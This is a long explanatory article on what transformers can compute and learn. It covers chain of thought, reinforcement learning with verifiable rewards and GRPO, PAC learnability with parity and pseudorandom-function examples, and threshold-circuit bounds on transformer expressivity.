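# What transformers can compute and what they can learn: chain of thought and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

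## Transformers, chains of thought and rewards for checked answers

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Two techniques have changed how people use them on problems that take several steps. With a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer and can reread them as it continues. With reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

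Chain of thought and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards both raise scores on mathematics and programming tests, but the reason is less clear. Some setting of a network's weights may compute a function even if training never reaches that setting. A better score could therefore mean that the model can now compute something new, or that training has found something the network could already have computed with the right weights.

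### What a transformer does with each token

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022), a specification in pseudocode, defines transformers as deep feed-forward networks with a self-attention mechanism. "Feed-forward" means the calculation passes through the layers once, from first to last. The network receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token and its position.

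Each layer then applies attention and a small feed-forward network, as *Attention with Markov* (2024) describes step by step. Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights for that token and the earlier ones, then takes the weighted sum of their vectors. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the transformer gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

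A transformer's designers fix its number of layers before training. A 12-layer model uses 12 layers to compute the next token, whether the question is about the capital of France or the product of two four-digit numbers.

The model gets round this limit through autoregressive generation, in which it picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) defines step s as drawing a token yₛ from the model's distribution given the text xₛ₋₁, then setting xₛ = (xₛ₋₁, yₛ). Drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities is called sampling, and always taking the most probable token is called greedy decoding.

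A transformer feeds each token it writes back into its bottom layer, so the information in that token can pass through every layer again. By the fourth written token, a 12-layer model can have applied up to 48 layers in sequence, though only the written tokens carry results from the top layer back to the bottom. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, describe this as a gain in "effective depth".

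### Parity, with and without steps

Parity is a convenient function for studying these questions because it is easy to state and can be computed in small steps. The parity of a chosen set of input bits is 1 if the set contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. For example, if the bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and all four are chosen, the parity is 1 because there are three ones. One way to compute it is to read the bits in order and keep a running parity, which starts at 0 and flips at each 1. The running parities here are 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last is the answer.

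Theorists often write a one as −1 and a zero as +1, so that the parity of a set of bits is their product. The chain for d bits is then x₁, x₁x₂ and so on up to the product of all d. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) use this chain in their experiments in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*.

Each link needs only two values, the previous running parity and the next bit. In the small transformer that Kim and Suzuki analyse, one layer can combine them. Attention averages the two values, giving +1 or −1 if they agree and 0 if they differ. The feed-forward part then maps +1 and −1 to +1, and 0 to −1, which gives the product of the two values. At the third step of the example, the running parity and the next bit are both 1, so attention averages −1 and −1 to get −1, and the feed-forward part returns +1, which represents a parity of 0.

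Without the intermediate steps, the learner has much less to learn from. If the bits are random, someone who knows all but one of them still has only a 50% chance of guessing the answer. Kim and Suzuki study a harder version in which the learner does not know which k of the d bits affect the answer.

### Prompting, written examples and reinforcement

People use chains of thought in three quite different ways, and claims about one often get carried over to another.

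Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out steps it would otherwise skip, without changing its weights. The user puts a few worked examples in the input or just adds "Let's think step by step". Any improvement comes from the longer computation and from abilities the network already had.

Supervised training on written chains does change the weights. It raises the probability of each token in the chain, given the problem and the correct tokens before it. Formally, it minimizes −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where x is the problem, yₜ is the t-th token of the written chain, and π is the model's probability. With the chain 1, 1, 0, 1, the model has four easy predictions to learn instead of the one hard prediction it would have with only the answer. But somebody has to write the chains. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, argues that human-written reasoning is hard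 to produce at scale, and that a model trained to copy it can do no better than its examples.

Reinforcement learning does not need example chains of thought. The trainer supplies problems and a way to check answers, the model generates its own chains, and training makes the ones that end in correct answers more likely. No one tells the model to use running parities. To learn to use them, it must first write something like them, by chance or because of earlier training, and those chains must then receive more reward than the others it writes.

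### The objective and the REINFORCE update

A rollout is one complete sampled attempt, steps and answer together. Let x be a problem from the training set D, let y be a rollout that the model, with weights θ, produces with probability π(y | x), and let r(x, y) be 1 if the final answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. RLVR looks for the weights that maximize

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ], with x drawn from D and y drawn from π(· | x).

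This is the model's average success rate on the training problems. Many implementations also subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model. DeepSeek gave that penalty a weight of only 0.001 in its R1 training. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University removed it in *DAPO* (2025), reasoning that a model learning to write long chains has to move far from its starting point.

The check is an ordinary program. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists symbolic algebra for mathematics, unit tests for code, proof checkers for formal logic, and wins and losses in games. The usual alternative is a reward model, a second network trained on human judgements, which trainers need for qualities like helpfulness that no program can verify. A program takes little compute and gives the same result every time, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds that it is hard to exploit as long as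 it checks what the trainer wants. That condition can fail, since wrong code sometimes passes weak tests.

A verdict of right or wrong has no slope for gradient training to follow. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, gets round the problem by differentiating the probability of the rollouts and leaving the score alone. For a single problem, J is the sum over all possible rollouts of π(y | x) r(x, y). Only π depends on the weights, and the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π. Hence

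∇J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ],

which the trainer can estimate from samples without knowing anything about the inside of the checker. The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update after one rollout is

θ ← θ + η r(x, y) Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁),

where η is a small step size. Every token in a successful rollout becomes a little more likely, and a failed rollout changes nothing. In this form REINFORCE looks very much like supervised training on the model's own successes. Trainers usually subtract the average reward first and multiply by the difference, called the advantage. This makes the updates less noisy, and it means that failed rollouts now push their tokens down.

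Three possible rollouts for the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 show how coarse the signal is. The chain 1, 1, 0, 1 is correct throughout and receives a reward of 1. The chain 1, 1, 1, 0 goes wrong at the third step and receives 0, even though its first two steps are correct. The chain 1, 0, 0, 1 contains two errors that cancel out, so it receives the same reward as the correct chain. A process reward, which also scores the steps, would distinguish these chains, but it requires a way to check each step. Barzilai and colleagues consider it the central difficulty of RLVR that the verifier does not show which intermediate choices produced the success.

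### GRPO, worked through for eight rollouts

Most current RLVR systems use some variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward and so provide a baseline. GRPO gets its baseline from the model's other attempts at the same problem. The model produces a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, and rollout i receives the advantage

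Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Every token of the rollout gets this same number. GRPO also uses PPO's clipping rule, which limits how much the objective can gain from changing a token's probability in one round. The limit is relative to the token's starting probability, so at the common setting of 0.2, raising a token's probability from 0.01 adds nothing to the objective beyond 0.012. The DAPO team noticed this effect on rare tokens and raised the upper limit to 0.28 to give unlikely choices more room.

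Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets one right. The rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. The correct attempt receives an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331, about +2.65, and each wrong one receives (0 − 0.125)/0.331, about −0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero. The standard deviation here is calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by eight, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Code that divides by seven gives advantages of about +2.47 and −0.35.

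| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none to penalize |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves, a bias that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. For example, the division multiplies the centred rewards by about 3 when one rollout in eight is correct and by 2 when four are.

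The extra weight vanishes at the extremes. If all eight rollouts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, and every numerator in the formula is 0. The standard deviation is 0 too, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Each advantage comes out as 0, and the reward produces no update at all. The model has spent eight attempts on the problem and learned nothing from them. (A drift penalty, if there is one, can still move the weights, and so can other problems in the same batch.)

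How often this happens depends on the model's initial success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01, a group of eight contains no success about 92% of the time, and a group of 64 contains none about 53% of the time. Parity is unusual because a blind guess is right half the time, so eight guesses all fail in only one group in 256. The difficulty with parity is that many rewards go to lucky guesses.

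DAPO addresses this by discarding groups that are all right or all wrong and sampling until the batch is full. Adding this step raised the model's score from 42% to 50% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers. The step makes better use of each update, but it doesn't help with the hardest problems, which it mostly discards. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this criticism and instead samples more attempts at hard problems.

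### From o1 and R1 to the models of 2026

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO with rewards from a learned reward model rather than from checked answers. Training raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. Later in 2024, OpenAI's o1 drew wide attention to reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, but OpenAI did not publish the training details.

DeepSeek published far more in January 2025. It trained its R1-Zero model by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with no supervised stage in between. The reward checked the final answer and, separately, whether the model had put its reasoning and its answer inside the required tags. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew much longer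 without any instruction to lengthen them. R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek trained the released R1 model on thousands of written examples before applying reinforcement learning.

By 2026, RLVR had become a routine stage of training. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as the last training stage for the language model Mellum 2, using only problems that a program can check. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, including GPT-5.6, to produce a long internal chain of thought before they answer. The range of checkable tasks has also grown. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) trains agents to repair software and work at a command line, and rewards steps as well as outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) includes tasks that a program can only partly check in the same GRPO loop.

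### More ability, or better use of it?

DeepSeek interprets its results as showing that reinforcement learning brings out new patterns of reasoning. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites a series of studies that found that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has difficulty raising the limit of what a model can solve.

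Parity shows why a jump in accuracy does not settle whether a transformer has learned a new function. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small transformers on rows of 50 bits, with the running chain included in a quarter of the examples and only the answer in the rest. After about ten million examples of next-token training, the models' greedy answers were still no better than chance. A short run of GRPO from a late enough checkpoint then raised their accuracy to 100%. But even a shallow transformer can represent parity, and before GRPO these models already wrote correct chains about a quarter of the time when sampled. Reinforcement learning made those chains the default output. Whether that counts as learning a new function depends on what it means to say a model "can do" something, and written steps may matter differently for functions that no shallow network can represent. Do steps and rewards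 enlarge what a transformer can compute, what it can learn, both, or neither?

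## Four meanings of "a transformer can do this"

Someone who says that a transformer can compute parity may mean that suitable weights exist, that examples are enough to determine the function, that a fast program could find the function from those examples, or that an actual training run would learn it. A proof of one of these claims may not settle the next.

### The definitions and their quantifiers

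A function f is *expressible* by a network if some setting of the network's weights computes f. The network's design (its layers, width and numerical precision) is fixed, as is whether it writes out intermediate steps. For inputs of d bits, this means that some weights θ make the network answer f(x) for every x in {0,1}^d. The definition doesn't require that training can find θ, and theorists often construct it by hand.

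Which functions a transformer can express depends on whether one θ must work at every input length or each length may have its own. If each length may also have its own network, as large as necessary, every function is expressible, because the network can store the whole table of answers. For 20-bit inputs, that table has 1,048,576 entries.

*Learnable from samples* describes a class of functions. If there were only one candidate, a learner could return it without looking at any data. So let H be a class, for instance all the functions that a given network can express, and suppose that one of them, the target, labels the examples. The usual definition is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning, which Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, sets out in full. A sample size m is sufficient for error ε and confidence parameter δ if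 some learner meets this condition:

For every target in H and every distribution D over inputs, if the learner sees m independent, correctly labeled inputs from D, it has probability at least 1 − δ of returning a predictor that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.

The ε is the "approximately" and the δ is the "probably". The learner may use unlimited computation. Theorists usually also want m to grow only polynomially with d, since otherwise the class of all possible tables would count as learnable. A learner tested on uniformly random inputs to a random table is wrong on half of the entries it has not seen, so it must see about 98% of the table to reach an error of 1%. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes a harder, agnostic version, in which the labels need not fit any function in the class and the learner only has to do almost as well as the best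 function in it.

*Efficiently learnable* adds a time limit. A single algorithm must meet the PAC condition for every d, in time polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/δ. The algorithm need not involve a neural network.

*Reachable by training* also fixes the algorithm. Given the network, starting weights, data, loss, optimizer and number of steps, the target is reachable if training ends, with probability at least 1 − δ, at weights whose error is at most ε. Reachability can depend on the starting weights, as it did on the choice of checkpoint in the parity experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues.

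| Sense | What must exist | What it must work for | Limit on computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressible | A setting of the weights | Every input, at one length or at all lengths | None on finding the weights |
| Learnable from samples | A learner and a sample size | Every target in the class and every distribution | None |
| Efficiently learnable | A fast learner | Every target in the class and every distribution | Polynomial time |
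| Reachable by training | Nothing more: the trainer has fixed the whole procedure | One target, one data distribution, one start | The budget of the run |

The four senses are ordered by strength only if the class and the distribution stay the same. PAC learning requires success on every distribution, but a training run uses data from only one. Gradient training can therefore do well on a favorable distribution even when no algorithm could learn the class efficiently on every distribution.

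### How many examples are enough

For a finite class there is a simple bound on the number of examples. The learner returns any function in H that agrees with all m of them. A function that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such functions, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ once

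m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For example, the class of parities on 50 bits has one function for each subset of the bits, so |H| is 2⁵⁰ and its natural logarithm is about 34.7. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the bound is 3,927 examples, although there are more than 10¹⁵ candidates. For infinite classes, a dimension replaces the logarithm. With two possible labels, it is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

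The same bound applies to neural networks. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^(16,000,000) settings, so it can express at most that many functions. About 1.1 billion examples are then enough to learn any of them at the same ε and δ. Any function that a fixed network of finite precision can express is therefore also learnable from samples, but the learner in the proof may have to try all 2^(16,000,000) settings.

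Without a limit on the size of the program, even endless data may not be enough to identify it. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) cites a 1967 theorem by Gold that no algorithm can identify every computable function in the limit from input-output pairs alone. But a learner that also sees each action of a simple machine moving over a grid can identify any such machine by going through the possibilities one at a time, though the time and memory it needs are exponential in the size of the machine.

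### Finding a parity by elimination

With parity there is no need to go through the possibilities. Write the hidden set as bits s₁ to s_d, where sᵢ is 1 if bit i counts towards the answer. Each labelled example is then a linear equation in the s's, with arithmetic modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Four examples with d = 4 might be:

| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
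| 0110 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 1011 | 0 | s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 0 |
| 1110 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |

These equations can be solved by Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations. Adding the second equation to the fourth cancels s₂ and s₃ and leaves s₁ = 1. The first equation then gives s₂ = 0, the second gives s₃ = 1 and the third gives s₄ = 0, so the hidden function is the parity of bits 1 and 3.

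With uniformly random inputs, exactly d examples determine the answer only about 29% of the time for large d, because some equations may follow from others. With d + 10 examples, the chance of failure is below 1 in 1,000. For 50 bits, that means 60 examples and on the order of 50³, or 125,000, elementary operations. If the inputs are not uniform, the equations may have several solutions, but the finite-class bound guarantees a small error for any of them after 3,927 examples, so parity is efficiently learnable.

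Ordinary gradient training may still miss it, because the gradient carries almost no information about which bits belong to the set. In the experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues, the transformers' greedy answers were still at chance after about ten million rows. The comparison with 60 examples is slightly unfair, since elimination assumes that the answer is a parity. But it rules out too little information in the data and too little computing time as explanations for the failure.

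### A function with a hidden key

No efficient algorithm, gradient-based or otherwise, can learn certain other functions. For example, a pseudorandom function F takes a secret key k and an input x, and anyone who has the key can compute F(k, x) quickly. Without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the function from a table of random bits with more than a negligible advantage, even if it chooses which inputs to query.

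Such a function is expressible. Its computation is a circuit of modest size, so a network with the key stored in its weights can compute it if the network is deep enough or writes out the steps. The function is also learnable from samples. A 128-bit key has only 2¹²⁸ possible values, and the finite-class bound requires 9,333 examples, though fewer are usually enough. If the outputs are single bits, each random example eliminates about half of the wrong keys, so around 140 examples should leave only the right one. But trying every key would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion keys a second.

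Even a cleverer learner could not replace the search with a polynomial-time method. Suppose a polynomial-time learner met the PAC condition with ε and δ at 0.01. We could give it examples from an unknown source and test it on a fresh input. It would predict the answer correctly at least 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99) if the source were the pseudorandom function, but only half the time if the source were a table of coin flips. The learner would therefore let us tell the two apart in polynomial time, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out. This argument applies to any polynomial-time learner, including a transformer of any design trained by any polynomial-time method.

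This obstacle can be avoided in two ways. The network can start with the key in its weights, which leaves it nothing to learn, or written steps can reveal the key, which makes it a different problem.

### Do the attacks of 2026 matter here?

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom functions exist. If P = NP, they do not, because a guessed key can be checked quickly against examples, and P = NP would mean that a key that passes could also be found quickly. Aaronson (2026) points out in *Every call* that P ≠ NP is necessary for secure cryptography but not sufficient, so proving it would not show that pseudorandom functions exist. Hard cases might exist but be too rare for randomly chosen keys to be hard. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* reviews a result that if NP problems were easy on average, agnostic learning would be feasible, at least on distributions that a fast program can sample.

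In October 2026 OpenAI refuted a well-known assumption of this family, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false satisfies a formula built from three-variable clauses. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on Computational Complexity, gives the new running time as 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), times a polynomial. This is below every 2^(cn) but still above every polynomial, and the definition of a pseudorandom function concerns only polynomial-time attacks. The algorithm also has no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The main effect is on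 theorems that assumed the hypothesis, whose conclusions may be true but now need another proof.

The results on lattices are more closely related to learning. Much of lattice cryptography relies on a problem called learning with errors, which resembles the parity exercise but adds noise. The learner receives linear equations modulo some number, each with a small error, and elimination fails because the errors accumulate as equations are added together. Cryptographers can build pseudorandom functions on this problem. At the end of November, the AI company Anthropic published a quantum attack on some structured versions of it. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that these versions have special algebraic properties that make implementations more efficient. An internal research version of the company's Claude model found the attack,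 according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers assessed the work. For structured lattices of fixed rank, the attack takes time n^(O(log n)), where n measures the size of each structured component. This is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. Against the smallest parameters in current standards, the attack would need well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Anthropic found no better attack by conventional computers, which transformers run on, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. The panel mentions separate conventional attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's result, but these are only slightly faster than exponential.

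AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, is the closest everyday counterpart to the hidden-key example. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack on a shortened version of AES. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the attack covers seven of the ten rounds of AES-128 and is 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor. It still needs an impractical amount of chosen data. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, considers ciphers like AES less exposed than public-key schemes because they have less mathematical structure to exploit.

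So the assumption stands for this example, which requires only that some pseudorandom function exists, not that AES or any lattice scheme is one. Particular schemes could still be broken, and Aaronson thinks it would take astonishing luck for every protocol now in use to remain secure.

### Longer inputs than those in training

A PAC guarantee covers only new inputs from the training distribution. If every training example has at most 50 bits, parity fits the data, but so does the function that equals parity up to 50 bits and 0 beyond, and no number of such examples can distinguish the two. Length generalization, meaning success on inputs longer than those in training, therefore depends on which of the functions that fit the data the network and its training favour.

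Transformers have not generalized very far in arithmetic. Papazov and colleagues put the best results at two to seven times the training length, even with special input formats, written working, and 95% accuracy counted as success. Their own small networks, which are not transformers, learned addition from records of a schoolbook procedure on numbers of up to three digits, and passed the tests at 5,000 digits, the longest tried. Gradient training can evidently find a rule that extends to much longer numbers, but these networks were helped a good deal by seeing every action of the procedure and working on an external grid that could grow with the problem.

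### What a prompt can teach

In in-context learning, a prompt changes a model's behaviour while its weights stay the same. If the prompt p contains some solved examples and x is a new problem, the model computes g(p, x), where the weights determine g. Fixing p gives a function of x alone. A prompt of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can select at most about 2^(15,600) such functions, while the weights of the million-weight network can select at most 2^(16,000,000).

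That can still be a lot. If training had produced a model that carries out Gaussian elimination in its written steps, the model could learn a new 50-bit parity from a prompt with 60 labelled rows. The model itself would be learning from samples in the full sense, though only because training had already taught it elimination.

A model can also take a whole program as input. Papazov and colleagues trained a 4,335-parameter network to run programs written on its grid. They used traces from five programs, and the network ran five others without retraining. Given enough space and steps, a language model that followed instructions as reliably could compute anything the user already knows how to program.

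The hidden key shows how the two cases differ. If the prompt includes the key and the recipe for F, a capable model may need nothing else. A prompt with 140 examples contains enough information to determine the key, but the model would still have to find it with a feasible amount of computation. The argument against efficient learners applies whether the model sees the examples in its prompt or in training.

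Prompting can therefore supply information as well as elicit written steps. It cannot change the weights to compute a function that training missed, and its effect lasts only as long as the prompt is in the input. Training the model on its own prompted answers can make the effect permanent, but then gradient training has to learn the function.

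## What a transformer can compute with and without written steps

A transformer of fixed depth can do many operations in parallel, but only a fixed number in sequence. Whether any setting of its weights can compute a given function therefore depends largely on how much of the computation must be sequential. Theorists study this by comparing transformers with circuits of logic gates, which they already classify by depth.

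### Three classes of problem

A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Each circuit has a fixed number of input bits, so solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length n. Theorists usually require that a simple program can generate the whole family.

TC0 contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits of constant depth can solve with threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1. NC1 contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with two-input gates and a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. P contains the problems that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time.

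Parity is in TC0. Take the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 and let Tₖ be a gate that outputs 1 if at least k of the bits are 1. T₁, T₂ and T₃ output 1, and T₄ outputs 0. The number of ones in the input is odd exactly when at least three of the four values T₁, not-T₂, T₃ and not-T₄ are 1. Here these values are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the parity is 1. With more bits, the circuit gets wider but no deeper.

Constant-depth circuits with only AND, OR and NOT gates form a weaker class, AC0. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that AC0 does not contain parity. AC0 lies inside TC0, TC0 lies inside NC1 because a shallow tree of two-input gates can replace a threshold gate, and NC1 lies inside P. Only the first of these inclusions is known to be strict.

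### Turning a forward pass into a threshold circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision. Logarithmic precision means that every number in the calculation has at most c log₂ n bits, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant. With c = 2, that is 20 bits for 1,024 tokens and 40 bits for about a million. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe the usual method of proof, which is to build a small circuit for each part of a layer and connect the circuits.

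Most parts of the computation need only a lookup table. For example, multiplying two 10-bit numbers is a function of 20 bits, which have 1,048,576 possible values. The circuit can use one AND gate to recognize each value and one OR gate for each bit of the answer. For an input of n = 1,024 tokens, that is about n² gates, which is polynomial in n. Division, exponentials and the feed-forward network's activation function can be computed the same way. Attention scores are sums of a few products, and the circuit can compute them for all n² pairs of positions at once.

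Softmax and the weighted average are harder because they add up n numbers, and a table for n numbers would be exponentially large. Threshold gates can do the addition. Suppose the numbers are 3, 1 and 2, or 11, 01 and 10 in binary. Each left-hand bit is connected to every gate by two wires and each right-hand bit by one, to match their place values. The number 3 then sends a 1 along three wires, the number 1 along one wire, and the number 2 along two wires, so each gate receives six 1s. The gate for "at least 6" outputs 1 and the gate for "at least 7" outputs 0, so the sum is 6. For n numbers of c log₂ n bits, the sum is at most about n^(c+1), so a polynomial number of gates is enough to test for every possible sum.

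Finally, stacking the layers adds their depths. If the circuit for one layer has depth 20, a 12-layer transformer needs depth 240 regardless of input length, though longer inputs need more gates. In one pass, such a transformer can therefore decide only problems in TC0. This bound is close to the best possible. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a result by Li and colleagues (2024) that transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if their vectors may grow polynomially with n.

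### Rearranging five objects

Now take five objects in a row, ABCDE, and a long list of moves, each of which rearranges them. The task is to give the final order. Four moves might go like this:

| Move | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap places 1 and 2 | BACDE |
| Shift everything one place right, with the last object going to the front | EBACD |
| Swap places 1 and 3 | ABECD |
| Swap places 4 and 5 | ABEDC |

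Parity is easy for threshold gates because it depends only on how many bits are 1, so counting is enough. In this problem, the order of the swaps and shifts matters. Starting from ABCDE, the swap followed by the shift gives EBACD, but the shift followed by the swap gives AEBCD.

A balanced tree still saves a lot of time by combining neighbouring moves in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. With 1,024 moves, this takes ten rounds. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) draws a version of the problem as lines that switch rows and uses this tree to show that logarithmic depth is enough. The problem is therefore in NC1.

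Tracking five objects through a list of rearrangements is also NC1-complete, as *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) notes, citing Barrington (1989), so a very simple translation turns any problem in NC1 into such a list. The main trick computes the AND of two bits, a and b, using two rearrangements, σ and τ. The full list is σ, τ, undo σ, undo τ, but σ and its undoing are left out if a is 0, and τ and its undoing are left out if b is 0. If either bit is 0, whatever remains cancels out, so the objects end up in a new order only when both bits are 1.

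For example, let σ move the objects around the places 1→2→3→4→5→1, and let τ move them 1→3→5→4→2→1. The four moves together send 1→3→2→5→4→1. This is also a cycle through all five places, so it can serve as σ or τ for the next gate. Each level of gates makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth c log₂ n becomes at most n^(2c) moves. With four objects or fewer, the nested cycles eventually cancel out, and TC0 circuits can solve the whole problem.

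No single transformer of fixed depth and logarithmic precision can find the final order in one pass at every length unless TC0 equals NC1. If one could, the problem would be in TC0, and so would everything else in NC1.

A chain of thought avoids this problem by writing down the order after each move, as the table does. At each step, attention fetches the latest order and the next move, and the feed-forward network looks up the result. There are 120 possible orders and 120 possible moves, so the lookup table has 14,400 entries however long the list of moves is. If each order has its own token, the chain has one token per move.

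### More tokens, more power

How much a chain of thought adds to what a transformer can compute depends on how the chain's length grows with the input. The table below assumes logarithmic precision and a fixed number of layers, and is based on the results that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect.

| Tokens written | What some transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
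| Proportional to n | Every problem solvable in linear time, but none that needs more than about n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

A logarithmic chain adds so little because there are few possible chains. With a vocabulary of two tokens, there are only 1,024 chains of ten tokens. A circuit can examine all of them at once, checking at every step of each chain whether the transformer would have written that token, and exactly one chain passes. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens raises the number of chains to about n^15.6, which is impractically large but still polynomial. So ten written tokens cannot replace the ten rounds of the tree, which computes 1,023 products.

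*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) proves the equivalence with P. One direction is simple because an ordinary program can run the transformer once for each of T tokens, comparing each new token with at most n + T earlier ones. This takes roughly (n + T)² operations, which is polynomial if T is. This count also explains why linear chains are limited to about n² time.

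For the other direction, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape of cells. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head, writes a new one, moves the head one cell left or right and updates its internal state. The transformer writes one token per step to record the state, the symbol written and the direction of the move. It has no tape, so it must use these records to determine which symbol is now under the head.

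Suppose the head starts at cell 0 and moves right, right, left and right. It visits cells 0, 1, 2 and 1, and at the fifth step it is back at cell 2. The transformer can find the cell by adding up the moves (1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 2). It then finds the last time the head was there, at step 3, and reads the symbol written at that step. If the head had never been there before, the transformer would read the original input.

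Attention computes averages rather than sums, though, so the same cell can produce different numbers. The average of the four moves is 2/4, while at step 3 the average of the two moves so far was 2/2. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by also storing 1 divided by the number of moves, which gives the pairs (0.5, 0.25) and (1, 0.5). Both pairs have the ratio 2 to 1, so layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales vectors, makes them equal.

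Li and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, simulate a circuit instead. Each token records the output of one gate, and the transformer looks up the outputs that feed the next gate. A chain of T tokens can evaluate a circuit with T gates, even at constant precision, if the size of the transformer's vectors grows with the logarithm of the input length. But the network must store the circuit's wiring, which can be different for every input length.

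In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng and colleagues (2023) studied arithmetic. A chain can simplify 7 × (6 − 4) + 5 to 7 × 2 + 5, then 14 + 5, then 19. They proved that a transformer of constant size can do this for long expressions if the arithmetic is modulo a prime, which stops the numbers from growing. Without the intermediate lines, a fixed-depth transformer would need a size that grows faster than any polynomial in the expression's length, again assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. Because the chain copies out the remaining expression at every step, an expression of n symbols can require on the order of n² tokens.

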